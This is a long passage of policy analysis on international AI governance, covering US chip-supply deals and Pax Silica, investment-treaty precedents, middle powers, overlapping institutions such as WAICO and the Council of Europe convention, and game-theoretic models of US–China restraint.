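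Bargaining also uses up a supplier's chances to ask for a standard. Suppose a country wants 50,000 chips and the United States could demand one thing in return, either investment in American data centres or an independent test of every large model trained on the chips. The investment brings jobs and an announcement within weeks, while the benefits of testing are spread over many countries and years, so a transactional government will usually take the investment. Once the buyer has its chips, Washington has less to offer in exchange for testing.

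*Further Back to the Future* (Goddard and Newman, 2025) extends this argument with the idea of neo-royalism, an international order in which small cliques around individual leaders use foreign policy to extract wealth and status for themselves. Protection and market access become private favours. Trump's advisers, for example, spoke of ninety tariff negotiations in ninety days. A country that failed to reach a deal faced a higher tariff instead of falling back on the trade system's most-favoured-nation rule, so it had to offer something for an exception. Companies made similar deals. Nvidia agreed to hand over 15 percent of revenue in return for better access to China, and the later H200 licences resemble that arrangement.

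On this account, a general rule would leave the leader with no exceptions to trade. Newman (2025) puts it more bluntly in slides in *Global Governance in Times of International Order Transformation*: "The point is the squeeze".

Favours of this kind are also insecure. A promise that rests on a leader's goodwill may lapse when that leader leaves office, and Goddard and Newman expect neo-royalist orders to face periodic conflict over succession. Favours can also come under threat while the leader is still in office. In mid-2025, the Trump administration signalled that it might revoke the waivers that let South Korean chipmakers keep supplying their factories in China with American equipment. This insecurity makes partners cautious about using up goodwill on a campaign for general rules.

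Goddard and Newman offer neo-royalism as an ideal type and say they are not predicting that it will prevail. It fits the Gulf deals, where terms differ by buyer and the president announced the results in person, better than it fits Pax Silica. The State Department offers many countries the same Pax Silica text, and ten new members joined in a single week in June 2026, according to MLex. A leader selling exceptions would have little reason to offer a standard text that everybody can sign.

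The idea of crowding out also assumes that general rules would have advanced without the deals. The Trump administration opposed global regulation of AI on other grounds, and would probably not have written a safety treaty even if it had sold no chips to Abu Dhabi. The deals more plausibly harmed the rules that other countries might have agreed among themselves.

### How deals could build rules

Investment treaties are the best-studied case of general rules emerging from separate bargains. Since 1959, pairs of countries have signed well over two thousand of them, mostly to protect foreign companies if the host government seizes their property or treats them unfairly. Companies investing abroad now have similar protections in many countries, even though no world treaty on investment exists. Rich countries tried to negotiate one in the 1990s but gave up in 1998.

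Competition between host countries drove much of the spread of bilateral investment treaties. The legal scholar Andrew Guzman pointed out in 1998 that developing countries had opposed the rich countries' standard of compensation when voting together at the United Nations, but had accepted it one by one in bilateral treaties. As a group they could hold out for better terms, but each country could attract investors away from the others by signing. Elkins, Guzman and Simmons tested this in *Competing for Capital* (2006), using treaties from 1960 to 2000, and found that a country was more likely to sign when its competitors for the same investment had done so.

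Treaty wording also spread. Allee and Elsig (2019) compared the texts of several hundred trade agreements and found that most copied more than half of their content word for word from an earlier one. At least a hundred took 80 percent or more from a single treaty. Copying was most common among governments with few negotiators, which needed a template, and among powerful states, which wanted to spread their own wording. Many investment treaties also contain a most-favoured-nation clause, so investors from one country can often claim the better treatment promised to those from another.

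So leverage and general rules can coexist, but the stronger party tends to write the rules. Alschner and Skougarevskiy (2016) compared the language of investment treaties and found that rich countries mostly made the rules and poor countries accepted them. Governments compete in the same way over AI. One that sees its neighbour receive chips has a reason to accept the same conditions quickly, and if those conditions included a safety rule, that rule would spread too.

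Pax Silica members already share a common text. The Lithuanian government's copy of the *Pax Silica Declaration* opens with the same words as the version Japan published. By Kertai's count, membership grew from seven countries in December 2025 to twenty-five by August 2026, which is very fast for a diplomatic initiative. Joining was also easy, because the declaration obliges members to do little. Only ten governments signed the San Francisco Declaration, which calls for closer cooperation on security.

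Pax Silica lacks two provisions it would need to work as investment treaties did. The first is a third-party clause entitling each member to the chips that another member receives. Without one, Washington can go on treating members differently under a common text. The second is a safety provision worth copying, which the Gulf deals suggest could be short. If every large chip licence required the data centre to report serious AI incidents to a common contact point, thirty licences would create something close to the general reporting rule that governments have not managed to negotiate directly. The United States already attaches reporting requirements to chips, but uses them to keep track of the hardware.

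Even then, the rule would apply only within the American network. Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, mentions criticism that the group is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and that it leaves out even Canada and Mexico, though he still thinks it well placed compared with the alternatives. China would not accept conditions drafted to keep technology away from it. Separate American and Chinese templates could each bring order among the countries that adopt them, but make a common rule harder to write.

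Some convergence between countries happens without a technology supplier. *AI's Shadow Global Governance* (J.P. Singh, Project Syndicate, 2026) reports a computer analysis of the topics in the national AI strategies that more than seventy countries have published since 2016. The strategies of EU countries resemble one another, as do those of Latin American countries, and Spain's fits both groups. Neither the US strategy nor the Chinese one clusters with any other. Singh takes this pattern as a sign that countries are learning from each other, but they may cover the same topics because they face the same problems, and similar topics are still a long way from similar rules. Even so, the results suggest that agreement would be easier among the other states than between the United States and China.

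### What middle powers can do

*Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) makes the most developed case for middle powers. It studies what Tran calls technological swing states, which have real technical capacity and ties to both the United States and China but cannot impose rules on anyone. Tran argues that these states benefit because AI systems are hard to understand. Neither great power can verify what the other's models do, and even full access to the weights may not explain a model's behaviour. Trust therefore has to rest on procedures such as audits and certificates, which a country that both sides find credible could provide.

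South Korea's strategy is to delay and hedge. It is an American ally, but more than half of its chip exports went to China in 2024. When the United States began restricting sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China in 2022, Seoul put off choosing between the two countries and obtained waivers for its companies' Chinese factories. Washington had a reason to grant them, because pushing South Korea too hard would have risked driving it towards Beijing.

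Singapore cooperates with different powers on different subjects. It has a dense network of undersea cables and data centres, and in 2019 it introduced a Model AI Governance Framework that industry groups adopted as a template. India tries to change what the negotiations are about. When it hosted the G20 summit in 2023, it promoted development and inclusion as aims of AI policy, and Tran finds that similar language appeared in later negotiations.

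These three cases are uneven evidence for brokerage. South Korea got a concrete result, but it was an exception for its own companies, which is what critics of transactional diplomacy complain about. Singapore's framework is closer to a general rule. India influenced wording, which is easier than influencing conduct. None of the cases includes a certificate that both Washington and Beijing accepted as proof. Tran cautions that the study does not offer a complete causal theory.

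All three countries have also signed the San Francisco Declaration, which makes it harder for them to present themselves to Beijing as neutral inspectors of American AI. Signing need not end their dealings with China, since South Korea has for decades been a military ally of the United States while trading heavily with China.

Leicht is more pessimistic about what middle powers can start. He thinks their governments have little to bargain with and know less about AI than those they would like to constrain. He cites Britain's attempt to establish a lasting series of AI safety summits, which lost its focus once more participants took an interest and France took over as host. But he thinks middle powers could provide neutral ground and experienced negotiators in a crisis, and wants them to prepare for that role. It is more modest than the role of Tran's brokers, and countries without chip factories,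 such as Switzerland or Qatar, could fill it.

Voters limit what these governments can promise. In the Philippines, tens of thousands of people protested against a proposed Pax Silica technology hub about the size of 3,000 football fields (Maxwell, 2026, *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest*). Such protests may force a government to withdraw from a deal, but it can also use them to ask for better terms.

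Leverage weakens with use, which gives the middle powers one advantage over time. Farrell and Newman expect states that fear a choke point to isolate themselves from the network or build around it, and Chinese buyers' weak interest in the H200 is consistent with that. Allies can damage the hub more than adversaries can, because they own other important parts of the network or could set up credible alternatives. If Washington pressured the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea hard enough, it could lose the cooperation that makes its chip controls work.

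Anyone who wants general rules therefore has reason to attach them to supply deals early, while buyers have few alternatives, and to choose rules that buyers will want to keep. South Korea is already hedging against its American ally. Its government has announced a fund of 100 trillion won, meant partly to help companies such as LG and Naver develop Korean models. If South Korea had to report incidents only as a condition of buying American technology, it would have less reason to comply as Korean substitutes improved. It would then keep reporting only if the warnings it received from other countries had proved useful.

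## Which multilateral AI institutions exist, and does having many of them help?

If every buyer of advanced chips had to report serious AI incidents, some office would have to receive the reports. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, already collects information about AI incidents. The United Nations created a scientific panel on AI in 2025, and China founded a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2026. Any of the three could offer to receive the reports, and there is no rule for which should take precedence.

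Supporters of this crowded arrangement say it lets governments experiment. Critics say it lets them avoid whatever rules they dislike.

### What a regime complex is

Kal Raustiala and David Victor introduced the term "regime complex" in *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources* (2004) to describe a set of partly overlapping institutions that govern the same issue with no ranking among them. They studied the rules on the genes of crops and other plants. The UN's food agency had treated these genes as a common heritage, open to everyone. The Convention on Biological Diversity then gave each country rights over the plants on its territory, while the World Trade Organization required its members to protect new plant varieties as intellectual property. A government that disliked one body's rule could press its case in another. It could also deliberately help write a conflicting rule there,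 hoping to force a change to the first.

Robert Keohane and Victor applied the idea to global warming in *The Regime Complex for Climate Change* (2011). They placed climate policy midway between a single comprehensive regime and a collection of unconnected bodies. Governments had ended up with this arrangement because their interests differed and none of them knew what deep commitments would cost. Keohane and Victor saw advantages in letting different groups of countries adopt different rules and change them as they learned more. But the parts had to be compatible, and the rules had to be clear enough for governments to know what to do.

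As with climate change, governments know little about the costs of a commitment on AI. Many countries produce greenhouse gases, so separate climate clubs can together cover a large share of emissions. But AI clubs could include 150 countries and still leave out the two that build nearly all frontier models.

In *Contested Multilateralism* (2014), Julia Morse and Keohane describe what dissatisfied states do when they cannot reform an existing institution. Some move the issue to another institution. Others create a new one to challenge the old, which increases the number of institutions. Morse and Keohane call this competitive regime creation. Germany, for example, led the founding of the International Renewable Energy Agency in 2009, after supporters of wind and solar power had grown impatient with the International Energy Agency.

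China's new organisation fits this pattern fairly well. *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese newspaper Economic Daily, justifies it by arguing that AI governance is badly fragmented and that developing countries have too little say. Giving developing countries more say is a good reason for a new body, but fragmentation is an odd one, since another organisation adds to it unless it replaces an existing one.

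### How forum shopping works

Forum shopping means taking an issue to the institution most likely to give you the result you want. Suppose a government wants foreign help putting face-recognition cameras in all its cities. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states, has a convention on AI. The government does not sign it because it calls for assessments of the impact on human rights and, according to Mobile World Live's *Nations sign first legally binding AI treaty*, provides for regulators to ban or suspend some uses.

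The government goes instead to the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency that writes technical standards. Engineers there can discuss image formats and accuracy without settling whether the police should have the system. The government also joins WAICO for training and access to technology. It has broken no rule, and when critics object to the cameras, it can truthfully reply that it follows an international standard and belongs to an international AI organisation.

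Forum shopping can weaken the convention even for governments that don't do it, because supporters may soften its terms to stop others from going elsewhere. But it can also help those who want strict rules. If one opponent can block a rule in a body that works by consensus, the rule's supporters can adopt it among themselves in a smaller body and invite others to join later.

Georgia signed the Council of Europe convention on the day it opened for signature, in September 2024, and signed the WAICO agreement on 31 July 2026, as reported in China Central Television's *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026). This is weak evidence of forum shopping, because neither signature yet obliges Georgia to do much, but it shows that a government need not choose between a body organised around rights and one organised around development.

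### What the mapping studies found

Early studies mainly sorted institutions into types. Schmitt's *Mapping global AI governance* (2022) classified initiatives by what kind of actor led them and whether they worked inside or outside an existing institution. In *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Tallberg, Erman and colleagues urged researchers to separate describing these arrangements from judging them.

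Johannes Geith, Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg then produced the first systematic survey in 2025, coding more than a hundred institutions. According to the summary in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026), the survey found that the institutions have no hierarchy, cluster in Europe and differ only weakly in what they do. The weak differentiation is a bad sign for a sensible division of labour. A hundred bodies might complement one another if one tested models, another collected incident reports and a third trained officials, but they are less useful if most of them write principles.

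The 2025 survey covered how institutions relate to one another, and it ended before the newest ones appeared. Guey and colleagues wanted to know what the institutions stand for and where WAICO would fit. In June 2026, a month before its founding, they coded fifteen prominent instruments from public documents. They scored how broad the membership is, from 0 for a narrow club to 1 for a body open to every state. They also gave up to five points for formal machinery, one each for a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership. Finally, they scored how strongly each text stresses certain principles (0, 0.5 or 1) and combined five of the scores:

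orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

A negative number means that rights and safety dominate, and a positive one that sovereignty, development and openness do.

| Instrument | Who may join | Orientation | Breadth | Formal machinery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO, as proposed | Any state | +2.0 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Statement on AI by the BRICS group of emerging economies | Club | +2.0 | 0.40 | 1 |
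| UN Global Dialogue and scientific panel | Any state | 0.0 | 1.00 | 3 |
| Global Partnership on AI | States that share certain values | −1.0 | 0.50 | 4 |
| Council of Europe convention | States that share certain values | −1.5 | 0.40 | 4 |
| EU AI Act | Region | −2.0 | 0.33 | 5 |

Only WAICO and the Chinese declaration that preceded it combine open membership with a strong leaning towards sovereignty and development. The Western-led bodies mostly select members by shared values and have more institutional structure. They also neglect the gap between countries that have AI and those that do not. Six of the eight Western and like-minded instruments scored 0 on a separate 0-to-2 scale for attention to this gap, and the other two scored 1. Guey and colleagues conclude that a second pole is forming in AI governance, and suggest that WAICO may become "a caucus with an address", where developing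 countries prepare common positions for larger forums.

The scores are less exact than they look. The sample is small, and the researchers chose it to include each of the main blocs, which partly explains why the results show distinct blocs. They report no test of whether independent coders would give the same scores. Four of the five researchers work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, which is another reason to want such a test. The formula also has three terms on one side and two on the other, so a text that gave full weight to all five principles would score +1, as if it leaned towards China's side. A score of zero can mean that a text balances the principles or that it barely mentions any of them.

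The study's biggest weakness is that it compares a proposal with working institutions. It scores WAICO based on China's statements about it, and founders tend to describe a new organisation generously. Guey and colleagues acknowledge this and make predictions that others can check. Two of them are that WAICO's members would be mostly developing countries and that few would also belong to the Global Partnership on AI, a group that rich democracies launched in 2020.

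The first of these has held up. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) lists ten African and twelve Asian countries among the founders, along with Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela. The overlap with the Global Partnership is small, with Brazil and Serbia belonging to both. Shared members could matter if either pole wants a go-between.

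### Where the United States and China stand

The table covers the bodies and summits that deal most directly with AI in general. Talks on military AI run on a separate track.

| Body or meeting | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park summit, 2023 | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul summit, 2024 | Signed | Attended but did not sign |
| Council of Europe convention, open since 2024 | Signed in 2024, has not ratified | Has not signed |
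| Paris summit, 2025 | Did not sign | Signed |
| UN scientific panel, vote on its members, 2026 | Voted against | Voted in favour |
| New Delhi summit, 2026 | Signed | Signed |
| WAICO, founded 2026 | Has not joined | Founder and host |

The only rows in which both countries signed are summit declarations without legal force.

**The Council of Europe convention** is the most ambitious legal text of the group. The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026) calls it the first legally binding international treaty on AI, but it does not bind anyone yet. In late October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* showed twenty-one signatures and one ratification, by the European Union. The Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026) records no further step in the first days of November.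 The convention takes effect three months after its fifth ratification, and at least three of the five must come from Council of Europe members. The EU is not a member, so at least three of the four remaining ratifications must come from member states. Even if all four came in December 2026, the convention would not apply before March 2027.

The United States signed the convention under President Biden on the day it opened for signature, and nothing suggests that the Trump administration will ratify it. Ratification might change little for frontier developers, because each party can either apply the convention's principles to private companies or take "other appropriate measures". Norway and the EU have chosen to apply the principles, the EU through its AI Act, while Ukraine chose other measures. A US government could also choose other measures and decide for itself which ones are appropriate.

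**The UN bodies** have far more members and much less authority. In 2024 the United States and China each sponsored a General Assembly resolution on AI and supported the other's. That September, governments adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital technology that called for an international scientific panel and a regular Global Dialogue on AI governance. The General Assembly set up both in August 2025 without a vote.

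The consensus broke in February 2026, when the Assembly appointed the panel's forty members by 117 votes to 2. Only the United States and Paraguay voted against, while China and most American allies voted in favour. Washington objected that the panel went beyond the UN's proper role. The panel still held its first meeting in July 2026, according to *Architecture Without an Architect?* (Chesterman 2026), a review of legal scholar Matthijs Maas's book on AI governance. A body that only assesses evidence can therefore survive opposition from the strongest AI power, but a body that set limits could not.

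**The AI summits** began as meetings about catastrophic risk. At Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, the United States, China, twenty-six other countries and the EU agreed that the most capable models could cause serious harm. Several governments set up AI safety institutes to test such models. Chesterman notes that within two years Britain and the United States had renamed their institutes, and the Paris summit of February 2025 had replaced "safety" with "action" in its title. Many attendees compared the Paris summit to a trade show. Some sixty countries, including China, signed its declaration, but the United States and Britain refused.

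India hosted the next summit in New Delhi in February 2026 and emphasised the benefits of AI and how countries share them. More than eighty countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the declaration. The US delegation again rejected global governance of AI, but the United States could endorse the text because the commitments were voluntary and mostly about spreading AI. The summit series has kept both powers involved by seeking weaker commitments from them. Geneva will host the next summit in 2027.

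Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed **WAICO** in July 2025, and representatives of twenty-nine countries signed its founding treaty in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Cao and Sun (2026) report for Xinhua, in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, that it had thirty-eight founding members by November and that China was the first to ratify. The Chinese foreign ministry described the organisation then as still starting up, with a focus on practical cooperation and training for developing countries.

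The AI governing body that China established is outside the UN system, as China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reports. But the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended the signing. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes him as saying that "every nation needs a seat at the table", though a rival to the UN could make the same argument.

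At the same conference, Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years. Even if all of them went to China's thirty-seven partners in WAICO, each country would average about twenty-seven a year. That would help a small ministry but do little to close the technology gap. Under WAICO's founding agreement, AI should be beneficial, safe and fair, but China has announced nothing so far to suggest that the organisation will limit what its members build.

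### One central body or a patchwork?

In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance Be Centralised?* (2020), Peter Cihon, Maas and Luke Kemp set out the arguments for and against a central body. Such a body would have more authority, and taking part would require fewer resources. A small country with three diplomats working on technology can follow one organisation but not ten. A well-designed body could also discourage forum shopping.

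However, a large organisation is slow to create and hard to change, which is dangerous when the technology changes every few months. Important states also stay out if the rules are demanding, so an organisation that everyone joins probably has weak rules. Cihon and colleagues concluded that a badly designed central body could be worse than fragmentation, because governments would find it hard to replace.

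Writers since then have mostly assumed that the world will get a patchwork of institutions. In 2023, OpenAI's founders proposed an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency for superintelligence, and Guterres supported the idea. Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick replied in the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that something "less elegant" was more likely, with several institutions covering different functions. Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues welcome the patchwork in *Network architecture for global AI policy* (2025). They argue that only networks can respond to the pace of AI, and that governments should extend them instead of consolidating them.

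The argument from speed is persuasive for some tasks. Two safety institutes can compare testing methods within weeks, and others can copy whatever works. The argument is much less persuasive for a limit on what companies may build, because countries that don't join a quick agreement can carry on as before.

Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore who was principal researcher for the UN's advisory body on AI, doubts that the choice of institutional design is the main problem. Maas's book, *Architectures of Global AI Governance* (2025), treats the patchwork of institutions as a source of experiment and learning. Chesterman counts more than four hundred uses of the word "we" in the book and asks who it refers to. He argues that humanity's need for global governance does not by itself give those with power a reason to create it.

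In Chesterman's account, that power belongs to a few companies, which decide what to build and when to release it, and to states, which control markets and key supplies, as American export controls on chips show. The Global Digital Compact illustrates the mismatch between the two, since governments commit to keeping their digital laws in line with human rights but only "call on" technology companies to respect those rights.

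Natorski's finding that states keep control of the decisions still holds for the text of an international declaration, but not for most of what happens in AI laboratories. A government can apply a declaration to laboratories by turning it into domestic law, and the American and Chinese governments could between them do this for nearly all frontier developers.

Chesterman also questions who takes part. The UN estimated in 2024 that only the G7 countries belonged to all seven of the most important AI initiatives, and that more than a hundred countries belonged to none. Membership has broadened since, through WAICO and the New Delhi summit. But Chesterman recalls that when governments discussed more ambitious institutions at the UN in 2024, there was "no appetite and even less money". Major changes in world order have usually followed a crisis, and Chesterman sees no consensus on AI that could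 bring about such a change without one.

This is the strongest challenge to both camps, because a central body and a patchwork of institutions both need the United States and China to cooperate, and neither design gives them a reason to.

### What many institutions can do, and what they cannot

Principles spread easily among many overlapping institutions. The OECD adopted a set for AI in 2019, and the leaders of the G20 endorsed principles drawn from it a few weeks later. China, which belongs to the G20 but could not have joined the OECD, thereby accepted wording that came from the OECD. Two years later, all the members of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, adopted a recommendation on AI ethics, though the United States was not a member at the time.

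However, agreement on words can hide disagreement about what they require. In 2019, Anna Jobin and colleagues found that eighty-four sets of AI ethics guidelines shared a few principles but differed widely on what these meant and how to apply them. The phrase "human control" in the US–China summit statements has the same problem.

Shared science also works without a central authority. There is now both a UN panel and the *International AI Safety Report*, which grew out of the Bletchley summit. Some of their work will overlap, but a government that distrusts one group of experts can check its conclusions against the other's. Both groups depend on developers for information about the newest models. If American companies cooperated with only one group, having the other would add little.

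The current mix of institutions has worked fairly well for technical standards. American and Chinese experts sit on the same AI standards committee, under the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission. Companies adopt such standards because customers and regulators ask for them, so nobody needs to enforce a treaty.

Max (2025), in *High vs. Low AGI*, expects this kind of technical cooperation to continue while governments keep their strategic AI programmes secret. Max also warns that such cooperation rarely eases the wider rivalry, citing Europe's purchases of Russian gas, which did not change Moscow's strategic aims. The paper offers a classification and no new data, but the example is a fair reason not to expect a standards committee to lead to arms control.

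Incident reporting is harder. Several offices could collect reports, provided they used the same definition of a serious incident. Suppose one office counts only physical harm and another also counts break-ins by AI agents. A government whose company had caused a break-in could report to the first office, be told that the event did not qualify, and say it had done its duty. A common definition would prevent this without requiring a single organisation to run all reporting. The OECD has published a common reporting framework that others could adopt.

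The patchwork of institutions does not place binding limits on the two leading powers, the United States and China. If the parties to the Council of Europe convention capped the computing power used to train a model, the cap would bind neither the United States, which has not ratified the convention, nor China, which has not signed it. A cap within WAICO would bind China but not the United States, so China would have no reason to propose one. UN General Assembly resolutions on AI are only recommendations. The Security Council can impose binding duties, but both countries can veto them.

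More institutions would not help, since each power can decline to join those too. Chesterman sees a similar pattern in the long-running talks on autonomous weapons, where the states best able to deploy the weapons have been the least willing to accept even non-binding commitments. Even the best-designed universal organisation would face the same refusal unless Washington and Beijing each came to prefer limits on both countries to no limits at all.

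## When does restraint serve both rivals?

Even if Washington and Beijing each preferred limits on both countries to no limits, an agreement could fail because each might prefer even more that the limits bind only the other. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show when that temptation ruins an agreement and when two self-interested governments can keep one despite it.

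### The race as a prisoner's dilemma

Suppose two states, A and B, decide every year whether to restrain their frontier AI developers or let them race. If both restrain, each gets the reward, R = 3. If both race, each gets the punishment payoff, P = 1. If only one races, it gets the temptation payoff, T = 5, and the state that restrains gets the sucker's payoff, S = 0. In the table, A's payoff comes first.

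| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A races | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B restrains, A gets 3 from restraint and 5 from racing. If B races, A gets 0 from restraint and 1 from racing. Racing is better for A either way, and the same goes for B, so both race and each gets 1 instead of the 3 each would get if both restrained. This is a prisoner's dilemma, named after a story about two suspects in separate cells who each do better by informing on the other. Levinson (2026) tells the story with the same four numbers in *Artificial Superintelligence, Certainty of Doom, and the Logic of Selfishness*. The numbers are arbitrary, and any others in the same order (T > R > P > S) would produce the same dilemma.

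*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts from a one-off dilemma of this kind between the United States and China. Cooperation would produce the highest economic growth, but in equilibrium the two countries sabotage each other.

Governments make most decisions about AI repeatedly and can respond to what their rival did last time. A model of a game played once is better suited to decisions that nobody can revisit.

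### How much the future has to count

Let d be the weight a government gives to next year's payoff compared with this year's. At d = 0.9, a benefit of 10 next year counts as 9 today. The weight reflects both patience and the chance that the agreement will still exist next year, so even a patient government has a low d if it expects the deal to collapse.

Now suppose each state restrains as long as the other does, and races for good after any violation. A state that keeps the agreement gets R every year, which adds up to R/(1 − d). A state that cheats gets T for one year and P in every year after that, which adds up to T + dP/(1 − d). Keeping the agreement is at least as good as cheating when

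R/(1 − d) ≥ T + dP/(1 − d)

which simplifies to

d ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

The top of the fraction is what the cheater gains in the first year. The bottom is that gain plus what the cheater loses in each later year. With the numbers above, the fraction is 2/4, so restraint can last if both governments value next year's payoff at least half as much as this year's. It is not guaranteed to last, because racing every year is also stable, since neither state gains by being the only one to stop.

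The calculation assumes that the victim finds out after one year. If cheating goes unseen for L years, the cheater collects T for all of them, and the condition becomes

d^L ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

For L = 4, d must be at least 0.84, so a payoff four years away must count for at least half as much as one today. The lag can be much longer. According to R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China*, the Soviet Union began a huge secret biological weapons programme immediately after signing the convention that banned such weapons. Russia admitted to the programme in 1992, twenty years after the signing. With a lag that long, d would have to be about 0.97.

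Restraint is also harder to sustain when racing could produce a decisive lead. If racing alone would let a state dominate its rival, the payoff from doing so, T, might be 20 instead of 5.

| Payoff from racing alone (T) | Years before discovery (L) | Lowest d at which restraint can last |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.84 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.89 |
| 20 | 4 | 0.97 |

Even these figures may be too optimistic if one state gains a decisive lead, since they are based on the assumption that the loser can still retaliate. A state that had won outright would not have to fear retaliation.

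People who disagree about AI agreements often disagree about the size of T. An essay in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, argues that the contest has no finish line and that a temporary lead brings "only minimal rewards", because military technology spreads quickly to other countries able to build it. On this view, T is close to R and restraint is fairly easy to sustain. People who expect the first country with superhuman AI to dominate the world must put T much higher.

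Governments could also try to lower T by agreement. Manheim (2026), in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, proposes a public promise to punish any defector by more than it gained. In the basic game, a guaranteed penalty of more than 2 would remove the temptation to defect. But someone has to be able to impose it, which is doubtful if the defector has a decisive lead. Manheim suggests, more speculatively, that a superintelligence created by defection could use the promise as a guide to remedying that defection.

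### When racing endangers the racers

So far, the worst result of a race has been coming second. Suppose instead that any race, even by one state alone, carries a 0.2 chance of a catastrophe that lowers each state's payoff by 15. The expected loss is 0.2 × 15 = 3, and it applies to every outcome except mutual restraint. T falls to 2, P to −2 and S to −3, while R stays at 3.

| | B restrains | B races |
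|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | −3, 2 |
| A races | 2, −3 | −2, −2 |

If its rival holds back, a state now does better by holding back too (3) than by racing (2). But if the rival races, the state still does better by racing (−2) than by holding back (−3). The dilemma has become a stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag together but each can catch a rabbit alone. It is stable for both to hunt the stag, and also for each to chase a rabbit. Babic and Wong (2026) argue that the global AI competition looks more like a stag hunt than a race. For them, the stag includes commercial gains and the prevention of mistakes, such as overestimating a threat and escalating in response.

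In a stag hunt, the obstacle to restraint is distrust. If A thinks B will restrain with probability q, restraint gives A an expected 6q − 3 and racing gives 4q − 2, so A should restrain only if q is above one half. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, likewise argues that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is constrained too. Wagman doesn't think this requires goodwill, because a government can expect its rival to comply out of self-interest if cheating is likely enough to be discovered and the consequences are serious enough.

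The change from temptation to trust depends on what the governments believe about the danger, whatever the true risk is. With these payoffs, a government must put the chance of catastrophe above about 13 percent before it prefers joint restraint to racing alone. Suppose A's estimate is 20 percent and B's only 5 percent. B's payoff from racing alone is then 4.25, so in a single round it will race whatever A does. A can foresee this and will race too, even though it takes the danger seriously. B's weaker belief still helps in the repeated game, where it lowers the d that B needs from 0.5 to about 0.31. But one worried government is not enough to produce restraint, and even two may fail if neither knows that the other is worried.

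There isn't much public evidence that both governments share the belief. In September 2026 each dismissed warnings about AI as a ploy to help the other. *The AI accord leaves weapons out* (Mahmood, 2026) reports that China's spy chief has called AI a serious threat to Communist Party rule, but that is a fear about domestic politics, which Washington does not share. Chris McGuire, who led US–China AI policy on President Biden's National Security Council, thinks Beijing worries mainly about falling further behind (*How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, 2026).

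The result also depends on the risk of racing alone and the value of winning. If racing alone were only half as risky as racing together, because a lone racer could be more careful, T would be 3.5 and the temptation to race would return. If T started at 20, the danger would lower it only to 17, still far above R. A government that values the prize that highly can sincerely believe racing risks catastrophe and still race.

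### Relative gains

The best-known objection to this optimism about repetition, raised by Joseph Grieco in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988), is that states have to live with their rivals, so they also care about who gains more. Grieco wrote a state's utility as V − k(W − V), where V is its own payoff, W is its rival's, and k is how much the gap matters. At k = 1, racing alone is worth 10 instead of 5, because the state gains 5 over its rival, and the d needed for restraint rises from 0.5 to 0.78. In the game with the catastrophe, any k above 0.2 brings back the temptation to race.

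The objection is even stronger when a deal benefits one side more than the other. Suppose a freeze on AI development gives the leader 4 and the follower 2, because it also preserves the lead. If the follower cares only about its own payoff, it should accept, since racing gives it only 1. At k = 1, however, it values the freeze at 0 and prefers to race.

The leading state can object to restraint on the same grounds. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) starts from AI's potential to amplify a state's power, which is also why a gap in AI between rivals is alarming.

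Duncan Snidal replied to Grieco in 1991 that relative gains matter most between two states and much less as the number of states grows. His argument offers limited reassurance about AI, because two countries have nearly all the frontier developers. Robert Powell's reply the same year, *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, is more useful here. Powell argued that a state worries about a gap in gains when its rival could use the gap to attack or coerce it. If fighting would do the rival more harm than good, the rival's larger gain is not very dangerous. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, so a small lead in AI should be hard to turn into conquest, but a lead that threatened the other side's nuclear forces would be more dangerous.

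Governments can also negotiate over subjects that hardly affect the capability gap between them. The Carnegie Endowment gives the example of a technique that makes a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable. The United States would probably want even its adversaries to adopt it. Carnegie adds that the next safety advance could just as well come from China. A technique with the percentages reversed would be bad to share, and negotiators may not always be able to tell the two kinds apart.

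### Bargaining over the terms

In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998), James Fearon pointed out that governments must agree on terms before they can enforce them. A long future makes enforcement easier, but it also gives each government more reason to hold out for better terms, because it will live with them for a long time.

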